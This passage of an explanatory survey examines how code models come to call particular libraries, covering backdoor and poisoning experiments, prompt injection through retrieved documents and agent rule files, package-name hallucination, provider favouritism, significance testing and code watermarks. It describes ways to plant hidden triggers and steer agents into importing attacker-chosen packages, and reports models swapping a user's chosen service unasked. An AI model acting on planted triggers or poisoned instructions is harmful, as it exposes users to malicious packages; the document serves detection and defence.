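which equals 1 when the two directions are identical. Training on these texts should then have some of the effect of training on the secret itself.

They made 64 such texts for each secret and scattered copies through the data until the copies made up 0.003% of the tokens. They then trained new models from scratch and checked whether the correct token was among the 20 that each model ranked most likely at every step of the response. With five-token responses, it was among them 20% of the time for a model with 135 million weights, 80% for one with 360 million and 100% for one with 1.4 billion. The rate expected by chance was about 0.04%. If the largest model had not been trained on the watermarked data, the probability of such a strong match would have been about 10⁻⁵⁵.

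Appearing among the 20 most likely tokens is a looser standard than the model writing the response. The claim that the behaviour is absent from the corpus also needs qualifying, because the sample texts that Bouaziz and colleagues print contain short pieces of the secret, including its last two tokens side by side, though never the whole secret. These pieces don't fully explain the result, since a simpler method that placed pairs of secret tokens in random text gave far weaker evidence (a probability of about 10⁻³ on the largest model).

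The poisoned texts were easy to find even though they hid the response. They read as gibberish, and a standard quality classifier marked all of them as low quality. Bouaziz and colleagues conclude that a developer could filter them out. The secret prompt was also gibberish, so no programmer would type it. Nobody has shown that this method can plant a library call that an ordinary request would trigger, but a model can learn a planted response even when the complete prompt and response are not in its training data.

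### Learning a function from its outputs

A model can learn something from its training set that isn't explicit in any single example. Treutlein, Choi and colleagues showed this with synthetic Python in *Connecting the Dots* (2024). They chose 19 simple arithmetic functions, such as adding 14 or dividing by 3 and rounding down, and gave each a random six-letter name. A typical training example was a short program that imported one of these functions from an invented module and applied it to a number. The model had to predict what the program would print. No program contained the function's definition.

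They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on 96,000 examples, about half of them of this kind, and then asked it what each function computes. It could write correct definitions for most of the simple functions, but struggled with those that both multiply and add. It could also work backwards from an output to the input.

A model might answer "x + 14" often enough to be right by luck, so Treutlein and colleagues also measured how likely it was to give each definition when asked about a function it didn't fit. A model that picked one of the 19 definitions at random would be right about 5% of the time. GPT-3.5 did worse when the researchers put up to 200 of the examples in its prompt instead of fine-tuning it on them, which suggests that the fine-tuned model had worked out the functions during training and not while answering.

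The ability was unreliable. When asked to apply one function to the result of another, the model beat the baseline by only 6%, even though it had been trained on such combinations of other functions. The models are also old, and GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four of the study's other tasks.

The import line was always part of the prompt, and the model was trained only to produce the output that followed. The experiment therefore did not test whether a model would import an invented library on its own. It shows that a model can learn what an invented function does only from examples of its use, so a search of the training data for a definition or documentation may find nothing.

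The trigger can be missing from the fine-tuning data as well. In *Weird Generalization & Inductive Backdoors*, Betley, Cocola and colleagues trained a model to behave like the Terminator in the film sequels, where the character is good. When they told the model that the year was 1984, it behaved badly, as the character does in the original film. The model must have drawn the connection between the year and the original film from its earlier training. Betley and colleagues didn't test whether an attacker could do this in a realistic setting, or whether any defence would catch it.

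### Poisoned examples that need clean ones

The clean data around a planted behaviour can affect whether it shows at all. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) instructed Qwen3-8B to answer everything in German, then had it continue lists of numbers for a user named Michael. It produced only numbers, so the data contained no German. They fine-tuned a fresh copy of the model on 5,000 of these lists, and it never answered in German.

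They then added 100,000 clean lists, which the ordinary model had written for users with other names or no name. A copy trained on the mixture answered in German to 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael, and to none of the others. Longer training doesn't explain this, because training for as many steps on the 5,000 poisoned lists alone produced no German. Using twenty times as many poisoned lists without clean ones produced at most 4%.

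Number lists can carry a habit in this way because the two models started from the same weights, an effect known as subliminal learning. Clarke and colleagues explain the role of the clean lists with a simple regression model. Roughly, suppose that the tendency to answer in German is

*a* × (the prompt asks for numbers) + *b* × (the prompt mentions Michael).

Every poisoned example asks for numbers and has a link to German, so these examples only determine the sum *a* + *b*, where *a* is the weight on asking for numbers and *b* is the weight on the link to German. If training puts most of the weight on *a*, the behaviour will not appear when a test question is about something other than numbers. The clean examples ask for numbers but have no link to German, so they force *a* towards zero and leave *b* to account for the behaviour.

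The effect doesn't require subliminal learning. In another experiment, Clarke and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 600 examples that answered Michael with obsolete names of American birds. The model then answered 8.1% of general questions that mentioned Michael in a 19th-century manner. Adding 20,000 examples that gave other users current bird names raised this to 71.9%. But Gemma-3-4b learned the German habit without any clean data, from 100,000 poisoned lists, reaching 74% in one run.

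None of these experiments involved code, but the lesson probably applies to it. A tester who fine-tunes a model on a suspicious batch of files and sees no unusual imports hasn't shown that the batch would be harmless as part of a larger dataset. The "good" examples that Schuster and colleagues added to tie an unsafe call to one company's name may have worked similarly.

### A library memorised but not shown

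Liu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *In-Cell Learning*, trained models on text about cyclopts, a real library for building command-line tools, and then had difficulty retrieving that knowledge from the models. They used a version of cyclopts newer than the models' original training data. The training text described 67 of the library's functions and other named parts, including the order of their parameters (the inputs a call accepts).

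At first, the training text listed each part's parameters three times in Python's formal notation. The model fitted this text closely, and Liu and colleagues describe the library as memorised. But when they asked in ordinary English for details such as the name of a function's second parameter, the 4-billion-weight model was right only 2.7% of the time.

They then added sentences that stated the same order in prose, without the test questions' wording, and the score rose to 31%. Models with 1.7 billion and 8 billion weights scored 35% and 31%. The added sentences contained no new facts about cyclopts, so someone who had questioned the first model might have wrongly concluded that it had never seen the library.

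Two tests in code gave very different results for the improved 4-billion-weight model. In one, it had to complete an open cyclopts call by setting only a particular parameter. It succeeded 1.1% of the time, compared with 3.3% before the training. But this test mostly measured whether a model could follow the instruction. The original model completed only 1 of 56 such tasks with modules from Python's standard library, which it had certainly seen many times.

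The other test needed no instruction. Liu and colleagues compared the probability the model gave to the true parameter name with those it gave to several wrong ones. The true name was the most probable 37.9% of the time, compared with 14.3% before the training and 10.6% expected by chance. The same model therefore appeared fairly knowledgeable or completely ignorant about cyclopts depending on how they tested it.

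In these tests, Liu and colleagues allowed only very small changes to the weights, because they wanted to add knowledge without altering the compressed model file that a developer had released. Ordinary fine-tuning might make the same facts easier to retrieve. Every code prompt also already contained an open cyclopts call, so the tests don't show whether the model would use the library without one.

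The training loss, which measures how badly a model predicts its training text, isn't a reliable substitute for such tests. Liu and colleagues also trained a model on eight better-known Python libraries, one at a time, and scored it on ranking correct calls above wrong ones. For the requests library, the loss fell by the second-largest amount of the eight, yet accuracy rose by only 2.7 points, compared with an average of 10.7 points for the other seven. They think the model had already learned requests too well to gain more. This is plausible, but requests was the only library in the test that the model had learned so well.

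### Knowing about a library without calling it

Companies often have private libraries that no public model has trained on, and researchers have spent several years trying to get models to use them, usually by putting the library's documentation in the prompt. This tests knowledge from the prompt rather than from training, but it gives more direct evidence that a model can have the necessary information and still fail to call the library.

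Early results were poor. In *When Language Model Meets Private Library* (2022), giving one model a description of exactly the functions it needed raised its first-attempt success rate from 4.0% to 4.9% on one benchmark and from 0.5% to 2.4% on another. *Private-Library-Oriented Code Generation with Large Language Models* (2023) extended the comparison to more models, and many of the small ones still solved fewer than 5% of the tasks.

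Larger models are better at this but have the same problem. In *To See is Not to Master*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) built benchmarks from two recent libraries and gave each model full specifications of every function a task required. For tasks with numba-cuda, a library for running Python on graphics processors, the specifications raised the first-attempt success rate from 35.9% to 44.2% for a 70-billion-weight Llama model and from 30.0% to 39.0% for DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion weights.

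In the failures Zhang and colleagues examined, the models often left out a necessary call or made it incorrectly. One task with the other library, ndonnx, required converting an array before multiplying it. The prompt included the specifications of both functions, but the model skipped the conversion and the program crashed.

Success rates can also overstate how often the model calls the private library. Some programs passed the tests without calling it, because the model had written equivalent code of its own. So neither a pass nor a fail shows whether the model called the library.

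Training on synthetic code worked better than putting documentation in the prompt. Zhang and colleagues had each model write tasks and solutions for the library, build harder ones from these, and discard examples that failed automatic checks. Fine-tuning on the remaining examples raised success rates by 13.5 to 31.7 points. The checks were important because when the researchers just gave DeepSeek-V3 the ndonnx documentation and asked for 200 training examples, 46% had obvious errors when run, often calls to functions that don't exist. If an experimenter uses unchecked synthetic code to plant a library call and the model doesn't learn it, errors in the code may be the reason.

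Some coding systems also keep information about a library outside the model. The system in *Learning from Execution* (2026) stores, for each function, the latest code that used it successfully and advice drawn from past mistakes. A call can therefore appear or disappear when the stored notes change, even if the model's weights stay the same. To find out what the model itself has learned, a tester needs to run it without the notes.

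### How much a missing call shows

Suppose a tester thinks there is a 50% chance that a model has learned to import quickledger in the freight company's files. The tester runs some prompts and sees no such import. If these prompts would reveal the habit in 95% of the models that have it, the chance that this model has it drops to about 5%. If they would reveal it in only 30% of such models, the chance drops only to about 41%. (Both figures assume that a model without the habit never imports quickledger.)

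The tester usually doesn't know which case applies. The bs5 model might pass every test that doesn't involve web pages, and the first cyclopts model almost always failed when asked about a library it had memorised. More prompts of the same kind won't help if they all lack the right context or ask in the wrong way. A missing call is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned nothing, unless the tester has used the same prompts to bring out a similar habit in a model known to have one.

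## Other reasons a model calls a particular library

A model may import the same library repeatedly because the library is popular, because it comes from the model's maker, because the model tends to invent that name, or because something in the prompt suggested it. Researchers have measured all four causes, and they are common enough that a tester needs to rule them out before suspecting that someone planted the call.

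### Popular libraries

Models often import a popular library that a task may not need. *A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages* tested eight models released between 2022 and 2024 on 525 Python tasks, using prompts that didn't name the libraries in the reference solutions. For 305 of these tasks, the reference solution doesn't use NumPy, a very common library for numerical work. Each model attempted each task three times and, depending on the model, imported NumPy at least once in 25% to 54% of those 305 tasks. Some of these imports were probably reasonable, since a task can have several good solutions, but the study also found models importing NumPy for simple calculations.

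The prompt told the models to use at least one external library, which could have inflated these figures, but the same few libraries still dominated when the researchers dropped that instruction for two of the models. A tester who suspects a planted preference for NumPy might therefore find NumPy in half of the responses to triggered prompts and, without matched prompts for comparison, not realise that this is normal.

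Comparing two models can also mislead. The researchers asked each model 100 times to write the first code for a distributed computing project, which spreads work over many machines. Qwen2.5-Coder imported a library called Ray every time. Llama 3.2 and Mistral never used Ray and always imported Dask, which does a similar job. A tester who treated Llama as a control model would find a difference of 100 percentage points in Qwen's use of Ray, the largest possible, with no sign that anyone planted it. (All 100 requests were identical, so the difference might shrink if the wording varied.)

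Asking the model about its preferences doesn't help much. When asked to rank the best libraries for the same project, Qwen2.5-Coder put Dask first and Ray second.

For some requests, a model chooses the same library almost every time. Ye, Su and Qian (2025), in *ImportSnare*, had DeepSeek-V3 complete an import line under a comment about machine learning, and it chose scikit-learn in all 100 attempts. They had turned off the model's randomness, so the attempts were almost certain to agree, but turning it up made little difference.

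Models seem to use a much wider range of libraries when they work inside an existing project. Twist and Zhang (2025), in *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, examined 26,760 pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code) from five coding agents. The agents imported 3,988 different external libraries, while the models in the 525-task test used 32 to 39 each. Twist and Zhang suggest that the surrounding project broadens the agents' choice of libraries. The comparison is rough because the pull requests came from 1,832 projects in four programming languages.

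Only 1.3% of the pull requests added a new dependency to the project, so the agents were probably mostly importing libraries that the developers had already chosen. It is therefore unusual for an agent to add an unfamiliar library, and the addition is worth checking, but its rarity doesn't explain why the agent made it.

### Services from the model's own maker

Many libraries give access to one company's service, so a model that picks the library also picks the company. In *The Invisible Hand*, Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2025) asked seven models for code for 30 kinds of application, such as speech recognition and cloud hosting, without naming a provider. The median Gini index of the models' preferences was 0.80, where 0 means a model uses every provider equally often and a value near 1 means it uses one of many providers almost exclusively.

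Some of the strongest preferences were unrelated to who made the model. DeepSeek-V2.5, which is not a Google model, used Google's service in 98.6% of its speech recognition answers. Market share doesn't fully explain the preferences either. Amazon had 32% of the cloud market and Microsoft 23%, but in the cloud hosting task over 30% of the models' code used Amazon and only 2% used Microsoft. Zhang and colleagues infer that how companies collect data and train their models must also matter. But market share only roughly indicates how much example code exists for each provider, so the training data could still account for most of the difference.

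Models sometimes replaced a service the user had already chosen. Zhang and colleagues gave models code that used one provider and asked for ordinary work on it, such as fixing a bug or translating it into Java. In 2.0% of 571,057 responses, the model switched to another provider without being asked. The rate was 1.4% for the models that switched least and 3.9% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The web-page attacks were designed to cause unrequested swaps of one library for another, but these models made such swaps with no known attack.

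To find out whether models favour their own makers, one has to compare them with models from other companies. Catal, Wolf and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Favor Their Providers?*, tested ten models whose makers offer competing services or have close ties to a company that does. They also tested three models without such ties, from DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI. The 20 programming scenarios each needed an outside service that several companies offer. For each of the ten models, they calculated

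P(affiliated company's service | this model) − P(the same company's service | unaffiliated models).

When the models wrote code in a single answer, six of the ten showed a statistically significant preference for the affiliated company. The preference grew when the models worked as agents and wrote ten-file projects.

| Model | Affiliated company | Single answer (percentage points) | Agent (percentage points) |
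|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Google | +18.8 | +39.2 |
| Nova Pro | Amazon | +12.2 | +30.8 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | OpenAI and Microsoft | +7.9 | +18.2 |

An early choice often persisted. When Gemini 2.5 Flash used a Google service in the first file, 90.3% of its choices in later files with unrelated jobs were also Google services. Some of this may reflect the model's general tendency to choose Google, because the figure covers only projects that began with a Google service.

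For agents, listing the alternatives in the prompt reduced Nova Pro's preference for Amazon from 51.0 to 10.6 points but increased Gemini 2.5 Pro's preference for Google from 13.1 to 19.6.

The 39.2-point difference for Gemini 2.5 Flash is about as large as the trigger gaps that Yan and colleagues measured for a deliberately planted jinja2 call. But it comes from comparing different companies' models, which differ in their data, size and training, so the unaffiliated models aren't proper controls. The difference is good evidence that Gemini 2.5 Flash uses Google's services unusually often, but it is very weak evidence about the cause.

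Catal and colleagues warn against reading their results as evidence of intent. A company might include a lot of its own documentation and sample code in its training data without meaning to promote anything. Zhang and colleagues suggest that Google's own code examples could have influenced Gemini in this way, intentionally or not.

### Names that models invent

Models often import libraries that don't exist, so such an import isn't necessarily a sign of planting. In *We Have a Package for You!*, Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024) generated 576,000 code samples with 16 models and checked the recommended packages against lists of real Python and JavaScript packages. On average, 5.2% of the packages recommended by commercial models and 21.7% of those recommended by open models didn't exist.

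In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (2026) gave the same prompts to five models released between October 2025 and March 2026. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of each model's package mentions were of packages that don't exist. The one open model, DeepSeek V3.2, had a rate of 4.8%, within the commercial models' range. Small models still do much worse. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) reports an average rate of 24.7% for Python across eight models, some with fewer than two billion weights.

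These rates depend on what counts as invented. In the test of eight models, counting modules from Python's standard library as invented packages would have raised the average to 32.3%. Churilov's rates fell by about a fifth after corrections. The largest correction was for valid imports whose names differ from their package names, such as PIL, which is installed as Pillow.

*Names Can Hurt* (Raj and Sahu, 2026) may have the same problem. Half of the names its detector flagged were registered packages, which Raj and Sahu describe as low-quality lookalikes of well-known projects. Their examples include "pil" and "faiss", which match the import names of reputable libraries, so the model may sometimes have written a correct import.

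Many invented names recur, so recurrence is not good evidence that a name was planted. Spracklen and colleagues reran 500 prompts that had produced an invented name, ten times each. In 43% of cases the same name appeared in all ten repeats, and in 39% it never appeared again. They also found that 81% of the invented names came from only one of the 16 models. A tester can therefore easily find a false name that one model writes every time and no other model writes, which is the same pattern that poisoning that model would produce.

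An elaborate package name is also weak evidence of a planted call. Most of the invented Python names were not simple misspellings, and almost half differed by at least six characters from the nearest real package. About 9% were names of real JavaScript packages that the model had recommended for the wrong language.

In Churilov's study, five models from four companies all invented the same 104 package names, out of 2,282 invented names in total. Churilov suggests that the models picked up the same mistakes from public tutorials, or extended a naming convention too far. A poisoned public file could also reach several companies, so agreement between models doesn't rule out planting. An ordinary mistake in widely copied code seems more likely, especially since about half of the 104 names differ from a real package's name by one character.

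A package that is missing today may also have existed once. Churilov found at least 23 names in the models' output that had belonged to malicious packages before the registries (the public sites that host packages) removed them. A model could have learned such a name from real references to the package. This is probably rare, because Spracklen and colleagues could trace only 133 of 76,489 invented Python names to deleted packages.

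Models invent so many package names that some will recur in the same context by chance, which complicates any search of a model's output for odd imports. Even Claude Haiku 4.5, which had the lowest share of invented package mentions in Churilov's study, invented 605 different names in 39,969 answers.

### Documents and instruction files

A model can also call a library because its prompt mentions it, and coding tools often add text to the prompt that the user doesn't read. Many of these tools search a database for relevant documentation and insert what they find. Ye and colleagues attacked such tools by altering documents to recommend a fake package in place of a real one, then adding them to the database. They assumed the models were cleanly trained and left them unchanged.

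The attack succeeded more than 50% of the time for popular libraries such as matplotlib and seaborn, which draw charts. It could still work when the altered documents made up only 0.01% of the database. Ye and colleagues tested it in Python, Rust and JavaScript, with models including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1.

Instruction files for coding agents, often called rules or skills, can have the same effect. Liu, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Trust Me, Import This*, altered such files to make agents import a package they chose during ordinary tasks, an attack they call Dependency Steering. They report high success rates that carried over to other models and kinds of task. The scanners and model-based auditors they tried had difficulty detecting the altered files.

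Because an agent loads the file each time, the package can keep appearing across sessions, tasks and users. To someone who sees only the generated code, this would look much like a tendency in the model's weights. Liu and colleagues measure success as the share of ordinary requests for which the imports or installation commands include the chosen package. Rerunning those requests with the original file keeps the weights the same, so any reliable difference comes from the file.

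A tester who doesn't have the original file can run the model without any added text. If the model still calls the library, the added text wasn't necessary for the call. If the call disappears, the text may have suggested the library or contained the trigger for a planted call.

### Three hard cases

The model outputs the call in all three cases below. The cases differ in whether the model has learned to make the call in that context and whether someone planted the behavior.

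| Case | Output | Learned | Planted |
|---|---|---|---|
| The project's own documents mention a rare library | Yes | Not shown | Not shown |
| The maker openly trains the model to prefer its own toolkit | Yes | Yes, if the training worked | Yes |
| An attacker registers a false name that models already invent | Yes | Probably, if the name recurs | No |

A model may call a rare library because the project's documents recommend it. Suppose the freight company's project includes a guide that tells programmers to use quickledger for invoices, and a coding agent reads the guide and imports quickledger. The guide is enough to explain the call, so the call gives almost no evidence that the model has learned anything about quickledger, let alone that someone planted the call.

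The tester can check this by changing the library's name throughout the guide. If the agent then imports the library under its new name, it is taking the name from the guide. However, Rubel and colleagues poisoned models to copy a word from the trigger into the call, and such a model would also use the new name. It helps to run the test on an unrelated model as well, because an ordinary model should also follow the guide.

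The rest of the code may be more informative than the import. If the agent correctly uses quickledger functions that appear nowhere in the project, it has probably seen the library in training, but it could have learned those functions from the company's honest public code.

Someone might also have tampered with the guide, as in the attacks on retrieved documents. The call would then result from an attack, but not from a planted association, because nobody changed the training data. The company would need to fix the guide, and retraining the model would not help.

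**A maker's own toolkit.** Suppose a company announces that it has fine-tuned its model on thousands of synthetic programs that use the company's toolkit. If the model chooses the toolkit more often than it did before the fine-tuning, it has learned the preference. The preference is also planted, because the company changed the training data to produce it.

Planting requires neither secrecy nor harm, so the word applies here even though the company hid nothing and may have harmed nobody. If the company had trained the model to use the toolkit only in certain projects, the result would also count as a backdoor.

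The announcement is the evidence for planting in this case. Without it, a tester would have only a measured preference, like the one Catal and colleagues found for Gemini 2.5 Flash, and two innocent explanations would be hard to rule out. The company might have trained the model on its own code only because the code was well written. The model would then have learned the preference without anyone planting it. Or the company might add an instruction to every request telling the model to use the toolkit, and the model need not have learned the preference at all.

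**Invented package names that attackers register.** If a model keeps inventing the same package name, an attacker who notices can register a malicious package under that name and reach many people. In *Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations*, Willison recounts that the researcher Bar Lanyado published a harmless package under one such name, "huggingface-cli", and saw 30,000 downloads in three months.

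Registration is fairly rare. Churilov found that 25 of the 2,282 invented names, about 1%, had become real packages within roughly six months. At least one carried malware. Churilov didn't inspect the contents of most of the others, and researchers or defenders may have registered some of them.

If the name recurs across many differently worded requests of one kind, and rarely appears elsewhere, the model has probably learned to produce it in that context. If it appeared once and never again, only the first claim holds. Nobody planted the name in either case, because the attacker took advantage of a tendency the model already had. In the bs5 experiment, by contrast, the researchers put the false name into the training data.

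In both situations, an outside observer can see the same thing, a model that reliably recommends a malicious package. The package's registration date is of limited help in telling them apart. If the package appeared after the model's training ended, the model can't have learned the name from the package itself. But an attacker could put the name into training data first and register the package later. Ye and colleagues point out that an attacker who alters retrieved documents can also plant the name before registering the package. It would be more informative to find that an older model, whose training ended before the suspected poisoning, invents the same name.

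Whether the habit is planted can also change over time. Once the package exists, web pages and programs that mention it may enter the training data of later models. If the attacker publishes example code to make those models recommend the package more often, their habit is at least partly planted, even though the original one was not.

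## Testing for an association when the trigger is known

Sometimes a tester starts with a specific suspicion, such as that a model imports quickledger in files that carry the freight company's name. The tester then knows both the trigger and the target, so measuring the trigger gap is easy. Showing that someone planted the association takes more evidence. Dataset owners who plant watermarks have worked out many of the statistical tests for a similar problem, showing that a model learned a particular association from their data.

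### Four premises

The case for planting needs all of these to be true:

- The model makes the call more often on triggered prompts than on matched prompts.
- Control models show no such gap.
- Nothing in the prompt supplies the library.
- The link between the trigger and the library doesn't occur naturally in code.

A measured gap may be due to chance, which a significance test can check, or to something other than the trigger. For example, if the triggered prompts contain the freight company's name and the matched prompts contain no name, the model may be reacting to company names in general. The tester can guard against this by putting several other companies' names in the same place in the matched prompts.

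The gap may also be a habit that any model would pick up from the same code. An outsider can rarely train a proper control model to check this. Another company's model is a poor substitute, since clean models can differ as completely as Qwen and Llama did over Ray and Dask. If the planted files were public, the other company may also have trained on them, and its model would show the same gap, making a planted association look like an ordinary habit. An outsider's best control is probably an older version of the same model, from before the suspicious files appeared.

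A tester can usually remove any project guide, retrieved document or rule file that might supply the library, but a company that offers its model as an online service may add instructions that the tester can't see. A tester who can download the weights can avoid this by running the model directly.

The hardest premise to establish is that no natural link exists. The freight company's legitimate code could contain such a link, and a search of public code can't cover private code a developer may also have used. Synthetic training data makes this even harder. Suppose a developer has one model write thousands of invoice programs and trains a second model on them. If the first model repeatedly invents the same library for invoices, the second will learn an association that no human wrote or planted.

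If neither chance nor the prompt can explain the gap, the model has learned the association. Concluding that someone planted it also requires the evidence from control models and ordinary code. Even with that evidence, planting is only probable, because an accident in the data can look deliberate.

### A worked significance test

Suppose a tester gives a model 200 triggered prompts and 200 matched prompts. The library appears in 34 answers to the triggered prompts and 6 answers to the matched ones, so the rates are 17% and 3%, a gap of 14 percentage points.

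If the trigger made no difference, the best estimate of the shared rate would be 40 out of 400, or 10%. The standard error, which measures how much the gap would typically vary by chance, would be

√( 0.10 × 0.90 × (1/200 + 1/200) ) = 0.03.

The gap is therefore *z* = 0.14 / 0.03 ≈ 4.7 standard errors. The *p*-value, which is the probability of a gap at least this large in either direction if the trigger made no difference, is about 0.000003. Fisher's exact test, which counts the ways the 40 imports could have fallen between the two sets of prompts, gives nearly the same *p*-value.

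This result is convincing if the tester named the library and the trigger in advance. Suppose instead that the tester searched the model's output for 5,000 libraries in 20 contexts and reported the most striking case. That makes 100,000 comparisons, and chance alone would produce about 0.3 results this extreme on average. The Bonferroni correction allows for the search by dividing the usual threshold of 0.05 by the number of comparisons:

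0.05 / 100,000 = 0.0000005.

The *p*-value is about six times this threshold, so the difference between 34 and 6 imports is no longer significant. The tester can retest the association by running fresh prompts for only this library and context. This test makes a single comparison, chosen in advance, so the ordinary threshold applies.

The calculation also assumes that the 400 answers are independent. If the tester had taken ten completions of each of only 20 triggered and 20 matched prompts, completions of the same prompt would tend to agree, and the evidence would be weaker. With a correlation of 0.5 between completions of the same prompt, *z* would fall to roughly 2.0 and *p* would rise to about 0.05.

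Finding no imports is also limited evidence. If the true rate is *r*, the probability of seeing no imports in 100 independent prompts is (1 − *r*)¹⁰⁰, which is about 5% when *r* is 3%. A tester who sees none in 100 can therefore rule out rates much above 3%, but not lower ones. Some of the backdoors that Wang and colleagues planted with 20 examples worked only about 2% of the time, and a tester would have a 13% chance of missing one that weak in 100 triggered prompts. The same limit applies when a control model produces no target imports in the test.

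### CoProtector

*CoProtector* (Sun, Du and colleagues, 2022) proposes that programmers plant associations in their own public code to find out whether someone trains a model on it without permission. Each protected repository carries a notice that automated collectors should skip it. A model should therefore learn the association only if its developer ignored the notice.

Code models perform different tasks, so Sun and colleagues put three unusual features into each watermarked example, two in a function's code and one in its comment. A model that writes code from comments can learn to link the comment feature to the code features, while a completion model can learn to link one code feature to the other. In one version, the comment contained the word "watermelon" and the code contained the names "poisoning" and "protection".

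To test a model, researchers take ordinary inputs and make a copy of each with the trigger added. They record a 1 when the target appears in the output and a 0 when it doesn't, then compare the averages of the two sets with a *t*-test, a standard test for a difference between averages. The null hypothesis, the assumption being tested, is that the two averages are equal, which means the trigger gap is zero.

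Three models for searching, writing and describing code were trained on 394,471 pairs of Java functions and comments, plus watermarked examples equal to between 0.1% and 100% of that number. With 0.1% (about 400 examples) or 1% added, the test detected the watermark in all three models within 500 queries, and often within ten.

Adding far more watermarked examples sometimes weakened the test. At shares of 50% and 100%, the code-writing model, GPT-2, began to produce the target without the trigger, so the gap between the two sets shrank. Sun and colleagues suspect the model had overfitted to the watermark. The attack success rate alone would not have shown this problem.

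They also make the common mistake of describing the *p*-value as the probability that the model has no backdoor. A *p*-value of 0.01 means that a model with no backdoor would produce a difference at least this large 1% of the time. The probability that this model has no backdoor also depends on how likely a backdoor was before the test.

### CodeMark

CoProtector's features look odd in ordinary code, so a developer could notice and delete them. *CodeMark* (Sun, Song and colleagues, 2023) instead builds watermarks from ordinary code. Programmers can often write the same instruction in two ways. In Python, for example, both [] and list() create an empty list. *CodeMark* picks two such choices and rewrites the code so that the less usual form of one (the trigger) is followed by the less usual form of the other (the target).

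Sun and colleagues made four of these watermarks, two for Python and two for Java, and put them into collections of 412,178 Python functions and 454,451 Java functions. They fine-tuned two small models, GPT-2 (124 million weights) and CodeT5 (60 million), on the watermarked data, and trained both on the original data as controls. The watermarks barely affected the models' accuracy.

The test uses up to 1,000 of the watermarked functions, each cut off just before the target. Each matched prompt is the same truncated function with the trigger changed back to its usual form. The code in each pair therefore does the same thing and differs only in how one instruction is written. The table gives the *p*-values for models trained with a single watermark and for the control models.

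| Trigger (usual form) | Target (usual form) | Times embedded | GPT-2, watermarked | GPT-2, control | CodeT5, watermarked | CodeT5, control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python: list() ([]) | range(0, n) (range(n)) | 4,083 | 3.2 × 10⁻¹²⁶ | 0.86 | 0.0019 | 0.93 |
| Python: a call written out through the object's call method (an ordinary call) | print(x, flush=True) (print(x)) | 11,086 | 8.3 × 10⁻¹³ | 0.71 | 5.2 × 10⁻²¹⁵ | 0.83 |
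| Java: size() == 0 (isEmpty()) | null != x (x != null) | 4,645 | 1.3 × 10⁻⁴³ | 0.80 | 2.8 × 10⁻⁵⁵ | 0.76 |
| Java: new String("x") ("x") | indexOf(x, 0) (indexOf(x)) | 1,922 | 5.2 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.0 | 3.5 × 10⁻³⁰ | 1.0 |

All the watermarked models passed the test at the 5% level and none of the controls did. The number of embedded examples doesn't predict the strength of the result. GPT-2 learned the list() watermark far better than the one with nearly three times as many examples, while CodeT5 did the opposite.

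The paper words its hypotheses backwards. It calls "the target appears more often with the trigger" the null hypothesis and accepts it when *p* is small. In the standard form, the null hypothesis is that the trigger doesn't make the target more frequent:

H₀: *G*⁺ ≤ *G*⁻,

where *G*⁺ and *G*⁻ are the average numbers of targets with and without the trigger. A small *p* is a reason to reject H₀. A large *p* means only that the test found no good evidence against it, so the control models' values near 1 don't prove that those models have no association. The error is in the wording and doesn't affect the results.

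The evidence that CodeMark avoids false alarms is weaker than the *p*-values suggest. Sun and colleagues ran 16 tests on four clean models, including those in a further experiment, and none raised a false alarm. Even if the tests were independent, that result would be compatible with a true false positive rate of up to about 17%. They also allow an owner to embed several watermarks and conclude that a model was trained on the watermarked code if any one of them is detected. With two watermarks and a 5% threshold for each, a clean model would have nearly a 10% chance of being flagged, so the owner should divide the threshold by the number of watermarks.

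CodeMark also works only if the trigger and target are not naturally linked, and Sun and colleagues tell owners to avoid pairs that are. Such pairs could be hard to avoid when both forms are ones that real programmers use. Someone who writes list() where most people write [] may prefer explicit code in general and also write range(0, n). The control models showed no sign of such a link, but they had learned from the same collection of code that the watermarks went into. A clean model trained on another company's code might have learned the link.

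The prompts came from the training files. Models often memorise files they trained on, so using these prompts makes the test more sensitive, which helps a data owner find out whether a model trained on their data. But the model's output may partly reflect memorised functions, so the test doesn't show how often the trigger would produce the target in new code. Schuster and colleagues avoided this problem by writing a new file that contained the trigger.

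### Whether people notice the watermarks

Sun and colleagues asked 22 people with at least a year of programming experience to pick out suspicious code. The test drew on a pool of 50 short snippets, of which 30 were unmarked, 10 carried CodeMark watermarks and 10 carried CoProtector watermarks. Each participant had three minutes to check ten random snippets, then looked at the same ten twice more, with more information each time.

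| What the participants knew | Unmarked snippets flagged | CodeMark snippets flagged | CoProtector snippets flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| The code would train a commercial model | 27.6% | 15.6% | 43.9% |
| Some snippets might carry watermarks | 15.4% | 17.8% | 63.4% |
| How both methods work | 10.9% | 15.6% | 70.7% |

The participants easily found CoProtector's watermarks and mostly missed CodeMark's, even after learning how CodeMark works. They made only about 44 judgements of CodeMark snippets in each round, so the final difference between 15.6% and 10.9% could easily be due to chance. A reviewer with more time, or with a whole dataset to compare, would probably do better.

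CodeMark also needs a large share of the training data. When Sun and colleagues applied the watermarks to 10% of the dataset, six of the eight tests on CodeT5 models and two of the eight on GPT-2 models failed. In the Java tests on CodeT5, neither watermark was detectable. Sun and colleagues conclude that CodeMark resists dilution to 10%, which seems too generous for CodeT5.

### Watermarks from 2026

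Two newer methods avoid pairing one fixed piece of text with another, because a fixed pair makes a watermark easier to find and remove from a dataset. *DuCodeMark* (Chen, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) uses naming style as the trigger. In C programs, for example, it changes names such as file_count to fileCount, a style more common in Java. The target is a double line break in text that the program prints.

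They tested three code models of about a billion weights each, using 500 samples for every test. For code completion, the *p*-values of the watermarked models were all below 10⁻¹⁷. Those of the clean models ranged from 0.32 to 0.46, except in two cases where no *p*-value could be computed because the target never appeared, with or without the trigger. In such cases the rule for zero results is more useful than a *t*-test. No targets in 500 independent prompts would mean a rate of at most about 0.6%.

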